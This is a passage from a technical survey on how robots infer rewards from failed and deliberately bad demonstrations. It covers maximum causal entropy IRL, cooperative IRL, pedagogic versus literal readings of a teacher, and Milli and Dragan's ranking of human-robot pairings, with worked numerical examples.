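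*Maximum causal entropy* IRL is a common way to choose among the explanations. The robot picks the most random policy whose average features equal those of the demonstrations, because that policy adds the fewest assumptions. To find it, the robot starts with some weights, works out the policy they lead to, and compares that policy's average features with those of the demonstrations. If its own trips would be noisier than the demonstrations, it lowers the weight on noise and tries again.

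*Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* adds failed demonstrations to this method. The policy still has to match the successes, but it also gets credit for being different from the failures. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the full problem, which in slightly simpler notation is:

$$\max_{\pi,\,w_F,\,z}\; H(\pi) + w_F \cdot z - \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w_F\|^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mu^{\pi}_{S} = \mu_{S}, \qquad z = \mu^{\pi}_{F} - \mu_{F}$$

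Here $H(\pi)$ is the randomness of the policy $\pi$. The feature averages are $\mu_S$ in the successes and $\mu_F$ in the failures, and $\mu^{\pi}_{S}$ and $\mu^{\pi}_{F}$ are the policy's averages when it starts from the same places as each group. The first condition makes the policy match the successes' averages. The second defines $z$ as the gap between the policy's averages and the failures' averages, with one number for each feature.

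The reward ends up with two sets of weights, one from the successes and one from the failures, which the robot adds together. Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018), in *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the updates:

$$w_S \leftarrow w_S - \alpha\,(\mu^{\pi}_{S} - \mu_{S}), \qquad w_F = \frac{\mu^{\pi}_{F} - \mu_{F}}{\lambda}$$

The first update is the ordinary one, with step size $\alpha$. The second sets each failure weight to the gap divided by $\lambda$. Suppose the robot's current policy averages (0.4, 2, 1) and the failures average (1, 2, 1). The gap is (−0.6, 0, 0), so only spilling gets a penalty, which is 0.6 if $\lambda$ is 1 and 6 if $\lambda$ is 0.1. The method starts with a large $\lambda$ and lowers it step by step, so that the robot finds good weights for the successes before giving the failures more influence.

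Now suppose the failures average (1, 5, 3). The gap becomes (−0.6, −3, −2), and speed gets five times the penalty of spilling. The failure weights depend on how large each difference is, whether or not it contributed to the failure. The success weights can offset some of this, since the policy still has to match the successes, but only in situations like those the successes cover.

The starting points also matter because, if the successes and failures all begin in the same places, the first condition already fixes the policy's averages for both groups. The gap can't change, so in theory the failures have no effect on the final policy, though they can affect how quickly the robot learns it. If some starting points appear only among the failures, the failures can also affect what the robot does from those points. This fits the experiments on simulated and real-robot data, where the method converged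 faster and generalised better than ordinary maximum causal entropy IRL, especially when there were few successes.

Pan and colleagues used the same approach with a neural network instead of the weighted sum. The failed examples came from the learner's own attempts at path-planning tasks, so nobody had to demonstrate them.

### Searching near a failed attempt

In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) had a robot search near people's failed attempts, because someone who throws a ball at a basket and misses probably got most of the throw right. The robot learns the movement directly rather than learning a reward function.

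For each position of the arm, the robot fits bell curves to the speeds that the person used. It then replaces each curve with a *donut distribution*, a wide bell curve minus a narrower one with the same centre:

$$D(x) = 2\,N\!\left(x \mid \mu,\ \sigma^2/r_\alpha^2\right) - N\!\left(x \mid \mu,\ \sigma^2/r_\beta^2\right)$$

$N$ is a normal curve, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the person's speeds. $r_\alpha$ is smaller than $r_\beta$, so the first curve is wider. As the attempts vary more, the dip in the middle gets deeper and the peaks move further out.

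Suppose the attempts average 1.2 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the robot is exploring as widely as it can, with its peaks three standard deviations out. It will never choose 1.2, and is most likely to try 0.6 or 1.8. If the new attempt also fails, the robot adds it to its data and fits the curves again. The method isn't ideal if one throw fell short and the other went too far, because the right speed may be near the average the robot avoids.

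In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations*, Grollman and Billard (2011) tested this with two tasks that used a single joint: flipping a foam block so that it stood on end, and launching a ball into a basket. Both need the right speed at the right moment, so a robot making random movements would be unlikely to succeed. For each task, members of the lab guided the arm through two failed attempts. The robot then succeeded at both tasks. Grollman and Billard concluded that failures contain information about how to succeed, but that a robot with more joints would probably need extra help from the user.

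In *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Li and colleagues combined the two approaches. People in virtual reality controlled a robot's gripper and tried to pick up objects. They succeeded 87 times and failed 33 with a box-shaped object, and succeeded 76 times and failed 44 with a mug. Xie and colleagues stress that nobody failed on purpose. Most failures looked like successes until the last few steps, when the fingers closed slightly off a stable grip.

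Xie and colleagues' likelihood formula reflects this. One part treats every demonstration, including the failures, as an attempt to score well, and the other favours reward functions whose policies resemble the successes more than the failures. The method outperformed several existing ones, but they measured performance with a reward they had built from the successful demonstrations. This reward gave the highest scores to positions like those where successful grasps ended.

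*Learning Better Rewards by Understanding Failure Over Time* also relies on failures going wrong late. It deals with "trap states", from which success is no longer possible, and gives more weight to the later steps of a failed episode because they are more likely to contain the fatal mistake. This weighting makes sense when the demonstrator was trying to succeed, but a teacher who fails on purpose could just as well make the mistake in the first step.

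### The same trip under two accounts

The formula in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* uses only the average features of the failures, so it does not distinguish failed attempts from deliberate failures. But a failed attempt is evidence about the goal the person was pursuing, while a deliberate failure is evidence about what people should not do. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* draws a similar distinction, between deliberately suboptimal demonstrations and good ones spoiled by noise, and calls it "subtle, but critical".

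A small calculation shows how much can depend on it. A robot sees someone walk at speed 5 and spill the coffee. It knows that a spill subtracts 4 points and that noise doesn't matter, but it doesn't know whether people want their coffee quickly. Under the "hurry" hypothesis, each unit of speed adds 1 point, and under "take your time", each unit subtracts 1 point. The two hypotheses start equally likely. People can walk at speed 2 and spill 10% of the time, or at speed 5 and spill 50% of the time.

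If the trip was a failed attempt, the person was hoping to do well and chose each speed with probability proportional to $e^{R}$, where $R$ is its expected reward. Under "hurry", walking fast is worth 5 − 2 = 3 points on average and walking slowly 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so the person would walk fast 80% of the time. Under "take your time", walking fast is worth −7 and walking slowly −2.4, so the person would walk fast only 1% of the time. In either case, half of the fast trips end in a spill.

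Now suppose the person was acting out a bad trip. They chose both the speed and whether to spill, picking each outcome with probability proportional to $e^{-R}$, so worse outcomes were more likely. The worst trip is a slow one with a spill under "hurry", and a fast one with a spill under "take your time". The robot saw a fast trip with a spill.

| How the trip came about | Chance of this trip under "hurry" | Chance under "take your time" | Belief in "hurry" afterwards |
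|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt | 0.40 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| Deliberate failure | 0.05 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

In the first case, the robot becomes almost certain that people want their coffee quickly, because the speed was part of what the person was trying to do and the spill was an accident. In the second, it becomes almost certain that they don't, because the speed was part of the bad example.

This is only one way to model a deliberate failure. A teacher who wanted to isolate the fault might spill the coffee while walking at a good speed, and the speed would then again be a clue to what people want.

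How much a learner can infer from a failed attempt also depends on what the person could do. If someone steering the robot with an awkward controller can only choose between spilling a little coffee and tipping over the whole cup, a small spill is evidence that they were trying to keep the coffee in.

### Near misses and distant failures

Whatever the story behind a failure, the robot can usually assume that a success scores higher. Suppose it has seen the successful trip (0, 2, 1) and now sees the near miss (1, 2, 1). The speed and noise are the same, so they cancel:

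$$2w_{\text{speed}} + w_{\text{noise}} > w_{\text{spill}} + 2w_{\text{speed}} + w_{\text{noise}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_{\text{spill}} < 0$$

The robot has learned that spilling is bad. If it sees the distant failure (1, 5, 3) instead, nothing cancels completely:

$$w_{\text{spill}} + 3w_{\text{speed}} + 2w_{\text{noise}} < 0$$

Many different rewards satisfy this single inequality on three weights. People might dislike only spills, or only noise. Weights of (1, −1, 0) also fit, although they would mean that people enjoy spills and hate speed.

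Each comparison rules out half of the possible combinations of weights. If the robot starts with no preference for any direction in the space of weights, its beliefs change as follows:

| | Spilling is bad | Speed is bad | Noise is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any failure | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| After the near miss (1, 2, 1) | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| After the distant failure (1, 5, 3) | 59% | 80% | 68% |

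The near miss settles one question and leaves the other two open, while the distant failure shifts all three beliefs, most of all for the feature that differs the most. These figures depend on the scale the robot uses for each feature. If it measured speed in units one-tenth the size, it would become nearly certain that speed was to blame.

Near misses give the sign of each weight but not its size. Suppose the robot knows that people dislike spills and want their coffee quickly, and it then sees a failure of (1, 5, 1). The inequality is now $w_{\text{spill}} + 3w_{\text{speed}} < 0$, so a spill must outweigh three extra units of speed. A failure that changes two things at once is useful here because the robot already knows the signs and needs the trade-off.

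A weighted sum may also be the wrong way to represent the lesson. With any finite penalty for spilling, a large enough gain in speed would outweigh a spill. If the teacher meant that the robot should never spill coffee, however late the delivery, the robot needs a fixed limit on spilling as well as a negative weight.

### Learning when nobody does the task well

Kim and colleagues study what a learner can infer when every demonstrator is imperfect. They need a limit on how far each demonstrator's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. They then keep the set of reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit, rather than choosing a single best one. Each new demonstrator can shrink this set or leave it unchanged.

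The remaining reward functions can provably come close to the right ones in two situations. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost perfectly. In the second, the demonstrators together cover enough of the task to rule out the wrong reward functions, even if none of them is close to perfect.

They tested the second situation on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. They measured error as how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the learned reward, so zero would be perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, their method's error fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while that of a maximum entropy method barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. The maximum entropy method tends to give higher rewards to whatever people do most often, and 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past any given shortcut. When each new demonstrator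 knew one more shortcut than the last, so that the final one knew them all, the error fell to 0.002 for their method and 0.330 for maximum entropy.

Kim and colleagues also trained a small language model on arithmetic problems that it had to solve by calling five tools. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and made wrong calls with the others. The learned scores ranked the right answer above one with at most one mistake 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

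The limits are hard to know. If the learner sets one too low, it may rule out the true reward function, and Kim and colleagues' guarantees assume that the true function is never ruled out. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with high limits and gradually lowering them while checking the results.

This scheme doesn't handle a deliberate failure well, because each limit is only an upper bound on a person's shortfall. The largest possible shortfall on Kim and colleagues' scale is 1, so a limit of 1 for someone acting out a disaster rules out nothing, and a lower limit could rule out the true reward. But the method can also use information that one demonstrator did better than another by a certain amount, so a deliberate failure could be paired with a good demonstration.

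### Failures of the reward model

*Learning from Failures* uses "failure" to mean a pair of texts that the learned reward function ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. These are the learner's own errors, so they don't require a person to try a task and fail or to demonstrate it badly on purpose.

The researchers trained small language models to produce less toxic text and then tried to recover the reward used in that training. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of replies, one from before the training and one from after, and treated the later reply as better. Their reward function has a main part that learns from all the pairs and a correction that learns only from the failures. On the failures, the better reply has to score higher by a larger margin or the learner puts more weight on the error.

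Retraining a language model with the recovered reward reduced its rate of toxic replies to about 6%, compared with about 9% for a reward from standard IRL and 4% for the original reward. The best version was also better at telling preferred replies from the others, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of 0.802, compared with 0.760 for the standard method.

The evidence that it recovered the original reward more faithfully is weaker. According to the text, the version that finds failures from its own narrow margins had the lowest error on this measure, but in the results table its error is 0.822, compared with 0.709 for the standard method. Only the versions that used toxicity labels to find the failures did better than the standard methods, with a best error of 0.628.

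*Learning from Failures* proves that the stricter conditions leave fewer possible reward functions. That follows from making the conditions stricter, and it doesn't guarantee that the true reward function is among those left. Requiring a clear winner can exclude the true function if two replies are almost equally good. The paper acknowledges that its method may mistake a close call for an error, which may be why the version without labels classified replies well but recovered the original reward poorly.

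## Reading a demonstration as a message

Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person a robot watches is trying to do a task, well or badly, and isn't thinking about what the robot will learn. This is a *literal reading* of the demonstration. In a *pedagogic reading*, the robot assumes that the person chose the demonstration to teach it something. A deliberate failure only makes sense on the pedagogic reading, because someone who was just trying to deliver coffee wouldn't spill it on purpose.

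### A game with a shared reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a prior over the possibilities and sees everything the human does. It does better if it learns what the human wants, so the human has a reason to act informatively even though teaching is not a separate goal.

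In one example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. A human working alone would make two staples. A robot that takes this literally learns only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, and its average estimate is 0.25. It therefore makes 90 staples. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each:

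| The human makes | The robot then makes | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 1.02 + 45.90 = 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 1.00 + 50.00 = 51.00 |

The human gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Making two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, while making one of each always leads to 51, so she should make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5. Acting as if the robot weren't there is not always the best way to teach it, even when the robot expects the human to act that way.

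Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning which parts of a map were valuable. An ordinary expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. An instructive demonstrator also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did significantly better with the instructive demonstrations, even though it still used a standard method that took them literally. It learned best when it expected the demonstrator to be somewhat imperfect. If it expected perfection, many different rewards predicted the same path, so the demonstrator couldn't help the robot tell them apart.

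### Showing and doing

*Showing versus Doing* describes how a person might choose such a demonstration. Someone cooking a chicken for dinner washes their hands and carries on. Someone teaching a beginner might make a point of washing them thoroughly, so that the beginner notices. The model has three steps, where $j$ is a path through the task and $R$ is a reward function:

$$P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

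$$P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j) \propto P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)\,P(R)$$

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

The first gives the chance that someone simply doing the task would take this path, choosing an action $a_t$ in each situation $s_t$ and usually preferring better actions. The second is what an observer would infer from the path. In the third, the teacher favours paths that would lead the observer to infer the right reward.

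Two experiments tested this, each with 60 online participants. In the first, people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal, and others for helping a partner work out the correct goal from their moves. If one goal is at the top right and another at the bottom right, moving right first could lead to either, so a teacher heading for the top one should go up first. For the two goals where the choice of route mattered, teachers took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the others. Teachers also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

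In the second experiment, the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and people in both groups knew which. The group doing the task took efficient routes, while the group showing it wandered across several safe colours and sometimes looped back, revisiting squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the other group. Because safe tiles had no penalty, the two groups still earned about the same number of points. A standard learning algorithm recovered the rewards better from the showing group's paths, even though it did not model teaching.

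### When both sides expect a message

A robot can learn more if it knows that the person is trying to be informative. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, build this into the shared-reward game with two rules:

$$P(a_H \mid s, b, a_R, \theta) \propto e^{\beta\, Q(s,\, b,\, a_H,\, a_R;\, \theta)}$$

$$b'(\theta) \propto P(a_H \mid s, b, a_R, \theta)\; b(\theta)$$

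The first is the noisy choice rule. $Q$ is the best result the pair can expect if the human takes action $a_H$ and the robot takes $a_R$ in situation $s$, when the robot's current belief is $b$. The human usually picks actions with a high $Q$, and does so more reliably as $\beta$ rises. Because $Q$ depends on the robot's belief, an action can have a high $Q$ just because it corrects the robot's mistaken belief. The second rule updates the robot's belief using Bayes' rule, with the first rule as the likelihood.

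Each rule depends on the other, as in Shafto and colleagues' equations for concepts, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it. Fisac and colleagues work backwards from the end of the task and find a fixed point at each step. A step can have more than one fixed point, as Shafto and colleagues' equations can.

In one test of the method, set in a simulated kitchen, a human wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach, and at one point she waits instead of adding it. A robot that reads her actions literally assumes she is acting as if it already knew the recipe, and it fails to work out what she wants. Given the same actions, a robot that assumes she is teaching it infers that she would have added the spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

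With four recipes, the pair's success depended on how reliably the human chose good actions:

| Human's choices | Standard inference | Both sides expect teaching |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The human was simulated and reasoned exactly as the robot expected. The comparison also changes both the human and the robot, because the human in the standard version ignores what the robot will infer.

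*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) tests changes to the teacher and the learner separately, using two simulated robot arms that stack blocks. The improved teacher got an extra reward in training when it could recognise its own goal from its movements, which encouraged clearer demonstrations. The improved learner got the same kind of training. With 100 demonstrations per goal, an ordinary learner with an ordinary teacher identified the goal 31% of the time. This rose to 50% with only the teacher improved, 61% with only the learner improved, and 69% with both. With 1,000 demonstrations, the gap between the ordinary pair and the improved pair was smaller, at 75% against 85%. Neither robot had a model of the other, so this is weaker evidence for reasoning about a teacher's intentions than for the value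 of clear behaviour.

### Praise and punishment as signals

A teacher can also let the learner act and then respond. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked whether people use such responses as payoffs or as messages. Suppose Fido's owner gives him a biscuit for each step along the garden path towards the house. Fido will learn the route if he takes a biscuit to mean "correct", but if he only wants biscuits, he should walk back and forth along the path forever instead of going inside.

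In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, people watched 24 virtual dogs each take one step on a small map and responded on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. Of the 39 people in the analysis, 36 gave responses that would have rewarded a dog for going round in circles. The analysis took account of their own answers about which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would accept, so misjudging what dogs like doesn't explain the result.

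In three further experiments, with 180 people each, the virtual learner adapted to feedback as it received it. Some learners treated feedback as a sign of which action was correct, and people taught them the whole task fairly easily. Others tried to collect as much reward as possible, and they learned to stay on the path but often kept collecting praise there instead of finishing. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual child instead of a dog.

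In simulations, the reward-collecting learners did learn the task from a teacher who gave a large reward only at the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden. But people didn't switch to a scheme like this when their praise backfired. They showed no sign of cutting rewards more for learners that exploited the rewards than for other learners.

The evidence doesn't perfectly fit a simple "correct or incorrect" code. In the first experiment, 16 people tended to reward any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. People also gradually reduced their praise once a dog had mastered the route. After the dog had performed perfectly for seven days, the total feedback for the longest loop was no longer reliably positive, although people still praised individual correct steps.

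People seem to think about punishment in a similar way. In the experiments in *Punishment*, they expected punishment to work as well when it only sent a message as when it left the offender worse off.

Jeon and colleagues propose a likelihood for praise and punishment. Praise means the robot's behaviour was at least as good as the person expected, and punishment means the expected behaviour would have been better. A robot that receives a "−1" for spilling coffee should therefore compare the spill with the ordinary delivery the person expected, and not treat the −1 as the size of the loss.

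### Reading a deliberate failure backwards

A person who demonstrates a failure shows the learner a behaviour and also communicates that it is bad. A learner that notices only the behaviour will draw the wrong lesson.

Take a simplified version of the tile game with two colours, orange and purple. Each is equally likely to be safe or to cost two points. There are four routes of equal length, which cross orange, purple, both or neither. A teacher knows that orange is dangerous and walks across it to show what not to do. If the learner applies the formulas from *Showing versus Doing*, with each route's chance under "doing" proportional to $e^R$, its beliefs are:

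| How the learner reads the route | Belief that orange is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Before the demonstration | 0.50 |
| The person was doing the task | 0.19 |
| The person was showing the task, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.25 |
| The person was showing the task, $\alpha = 2$ | 0.09 |

Assuming that the person is a teacher leaves the problem unsolved, and assuming that she is a careful teacher makes it worse. In this model, a teacher who wants to warn about orange has to walk around it, and the more carefully she chooses, the less likely she is to step on it.

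Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, found a similar reversal with demonstrators who were doing their best. They simulated robots that were wrong about which demonstrations the person could have given. For example, if a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap ones, a robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging.

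The robot made the worst errors when its list of the person's options included a best option that she didn't have and left out some that she did. Her choice could then be the worst one on the robot's list. In one case, both of her possible routes crossed a lot of lava, and she took the slightly better one. The robot assumed she could have taken shorter routes with less lava, so it concluded that she wanted long routes and lava. The average loss in this group of cases was 2.059, compared with 0.228 when the robot's list included all the person's options and some extra ones. A few very large losses account for much of the difference, since the typical loss was zero in both groups.

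Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a longer list of possible demonstrations. This can help when the teacher is honestly trying to do the task well, because the list will probably include something worse than what she did. It helps less when she fails on purpose, since she may well have picked something near the bottom of any list. Even with an accurate list of her options, the robot can misinterpret why she chose that one.

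### A likelihood for a deliberate failure

The observation has to include the signal as well as the behaviour. Let $\xi$ be the route and $m$ the mark that comes with it, such as "do this" or "don't do this". A learner that ignores why the teacher picked the route would reason:

$$P_{\text{literal}}(\theta \mid \xi, m) \propto P(m \mid \xi, \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the true reward, and $P(m \mid \xi, \theta)$ is the chance that the teacher would give the route this mark if $\theta$ were true. The teacher then chooses a route and a mark together:

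$$P_{\text{teacher}}(\xi, m \mid \theta) = \frac{P_{\text{literal}}(\theta \mid \xi, m)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{(\xi', m') \in C} P_{\text{literal}}(\theta \mid \xi', m')^{\alpha}}$$

The set $C$ contains every pair of route and mark she could have used, so it has to include bad routes marked as bad. The learner multiplies this likelihood by its prior. This is the helpful sampling formula from the petty cash example, with routes in place of purchases.

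If the teacher marks a route as bad exactly when it crosses a dangerous tile, then marking the orange route "don't do this" makes the learner certain that orange is dangerous. A less reliable mark gives weaker evidence. In Jeon and colleagues' model of punishment, the teacher compares the route with an expected one. If the expected route is the safe one and $\beta = 1$, a literal learner's belief that orange is dangerous would rise only to 0.64, because the teacher would punish a harmless route half the time for being only as good as the expected one.

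The options in $C$ affect what the learner can infer about purple. If the teacher could have shown either good or bad routes, her choice of the orange one leaves the chance that purple is safe at 0.50 when marks are reliable and $\alpha$ is 1. If she had already decided to show a bad route, that chance rises to 0.62, because if both colours were dangerous she could just as easily have crossed purple alone, and would have been less likely to show a bad orange route. Jeon and colleagues similarly suggest that a robot should treat a person's choice between types of feedback as evidence too.

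A simpler approach is to reverse the sign of the reward, as in the earlier example of someone acting out a bad coffee delivery. This may work for a coach who exaggerates a terrible serve, but not for teachers who stay close to the boundary, as those in the rectangle game did. The formula above allows for both because it favours the most informative example.

### What the published models include

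The models in this section each have part of this likelihood, as do two from earlier:

| Model | A teacher picks the behaviour to inform the learner | A signal can mark it as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, as tested | Yes | No |
| *Showing versus Doing* | Yes | No |
| Fisac and colleagues, as tested | Yes | No |
| Caselles-Dupré and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Jeon and colleagues, for punishment | No, the robot acts | Yes |
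| Ho and colleagues, for learners that read signals | No, the learner acts | Yes |
| *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure* | No | Yes |
| Shafto and colleagues | Yes, for concepts | Yes |

The model by Shafto and colleagues has both parts, but it covers teaching concepts, such as the position of a rectangle, not rewards for a sequence of actions. The shared-reward game could also include both parts. Its definition doesn't limit what counts as a human action, so saying "don't do this" could be one, although the robots that researchers have tested had no such action to interpret. Jeon and colleagues also offer a general method for handling new kinds of feedback, but their formula for demonstrations treats every demonstration as an attempt to do well.

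People teaching robots signal when they are showing a negative example. One participant in *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions For Natural Interactive Task Learning* (2021) had been teaching with cube-shaped blocks, then moved a cylinder onto the table and said, "There are some blocks that are not shaped like cubes." Others also gave negative information, presumably to help the robot learn the limits of a concept. A robot that recorded only the cylinder's movement would have missed that the cylinder was there to show that not all blocks are cubes.

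Some robot-learning research leaves little room for teaching with deliberately bad examples. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) defines incorrect demonstrations as ones that are not examples of the target skill, and calls them the most fundamental teaching failure. That description fits a teacher who tried to show the skill and got it wrong. A system that discards every unsuccessful demonstration for this reason won't mistake a deliberate failure for an example to copy, but it also loses what the teacher meant to convey.

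## Acting when unsure why the example was shown

A learner that can interpret a deliberately bad example still has to recognise when it is being shown one. It can mistake a lesson for ordinary behaviour, or the reverse. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked which mistake is safer.

In one example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, someone who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either, while someone teaching the robot always takes the grass. The robot starts from even odds and sees a person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is just going somewhere, it gives a probability of 2/3 that grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, which is too strong a conclusion if the person was only walking to work.

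### Ranking the four pairings

Let $H_0$ be a person who simply does the task and $R_0$ the robot that responds best to such a person. $H_1$ is a person who teaches $R_0$, and $R_1$ is the robot that responds best to $H_1$. The person and the robot share a payoff, which could be the reward the robot goes on to earn or the accuracy of its guess. Writing $U_{ij}$ for the payoff when person $H_i$ works with robot $R_j$, Milli and Dragan's result is

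$$U_{11} \ \ge\ U_{10} \ \ge\ U_{00} \ \ge\ U_{01}$$

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

1. $R_1$ is the best response to $H_1$, so $R_0$ can't do better with that person.
2. $H_1$ does at least as well with $R_0$ as $H_0$ does.
3. $R_0$ is the best response to $H_0$, so $R_1$ can't do better with that person.

In any task with a shared payoff, a literal robot with a person who is teaching therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a person who isn't. The person doesn't have to teach perfectly, or even rationally, as long as her teaching doesn't make the literal robot do worse.

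The robots must meet a stricter condition, because each must respond as well as possible to the person it expects. In the block-stacking simulations by Caselles-Dupré and colleagues, the improved learner did much better than the ordinary one when both had an ordinary teacher, which reverses the third inequality. The proof didn't apply because the ordinary learner wasn't making the best use of what it saw.

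The second inequality compares two people, but a designer can choose only the robot. For that choice, the ranking shows that the literal robot has the better worst case, though its average may be lower. If half of all users teach, the pedagogic robot has the higher average whenever it gains more with the teachers than it loses with everyone else, and the ranking doesn't give the size of either gap.

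### The test on 60 people

Milli and Dragan tested the four pairings on the coloured-tile demonstrations by the 60 people in *Showing versus Doing*. They counted a robot as right if it gave the highest probability to the true combination of safe and dangerous colours, out of eight possible combinations.

The settings for the models of people came from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). In that version, a teacher values both points in the grid and each step that raises a literal observer's belief in the true reward.

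| Robot | What the people were doing | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic | Teaching | 1 | 2 |
| Literal | Teaching | 2 | 1 |
| Literal | Just the task | 3 | 3 |
| Pedagogic | Just the task | 4 | 4 |

The literal robot did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pedagogic robot did with people who were just doing the task, as the theorem predicts. But when people were teaching, the literal robot also did at least as well as the pedagogic one, with no significant difference between them. The pedagogic robot should have had a clear advantage there, as it did in simulations with model teachers.

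Milli and Dragan suspected that some of the people asked to teach had behaved literally. The literal model fit better for 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of those teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

That explains only part of the result, because at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have outperformed the literal one. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified, and that the literal robot performs better when they do.

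They also tried a model in which each person can switch between teaching and simply acting at each move. An even mixture fitted the teachers best, but adding just 1% of either model to the other greatly improved the fit, probably because each model alone treats some of the moves people made as almost impossible. Giving the pedagogic robot the mixed model did not make its guesses more accurate, though.

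### Why better predictions can give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan explain this with a small example. There are two possible goals, A and B, which the robot considers equally likely, and three possible actions. The data contain three actions by people with goal A and six by people with goal B. Two models agree about goal A but differ about goal B:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
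| Goal A, in the data and both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal B, in the data | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal B, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal B, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model matches the data exactly, and the nine actions are four times as probable under it as under the second. To infer a goal, though, the robot only needs help with action 2, since the other two actions each fit a single goal. Action 2 appears three times, once with goal A and twice with goal B. The first model gives each goal a probability of 1/2, so the probability it gives to all three correct goals is $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$. The second gives goal B a probability of 2/3, which comes to $(1/3)(2/3)^2 = 0.148$. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result.)

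The second model does better here because its error offsets an error in the robot's prior, which treats the two goals as equally likely even though goal B is twice as common in the data as goal A. With a prior of 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128. Even with a correct prior, a model can get better at predicting details unrelated to the goal, such as how often people pause, while getting worse at predicting the few moves that reveal the goal.

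Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful about improving the models. They first prove a bad result. When actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, if the person's quirks fall on exactly the actions in the data. They consider this unlikely in practice. Under a smoothness condition, they then prove that

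$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \ \le\ \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the reward. On the right, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's predictions $\tilde\pi$ are from the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$, and $c$ describes how sharply behaviour depends on the reward. The condition roughly means that once an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it can't become more attractive again as the reward rises further. A better model lowers the upper bound on the error, but the error can still rise within that bound, so this is compatible with Milli and Dragan's example.

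A literal reading can also be badly wrong. *Human irrationality* (2021) looked at robots that assume people choose sensibly, with some random noise. It found that wrongly assuming this did much more damage than irrational behaviour the robot knew about. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because she hasn't considered a larger one further away. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that the far one can't be much better.

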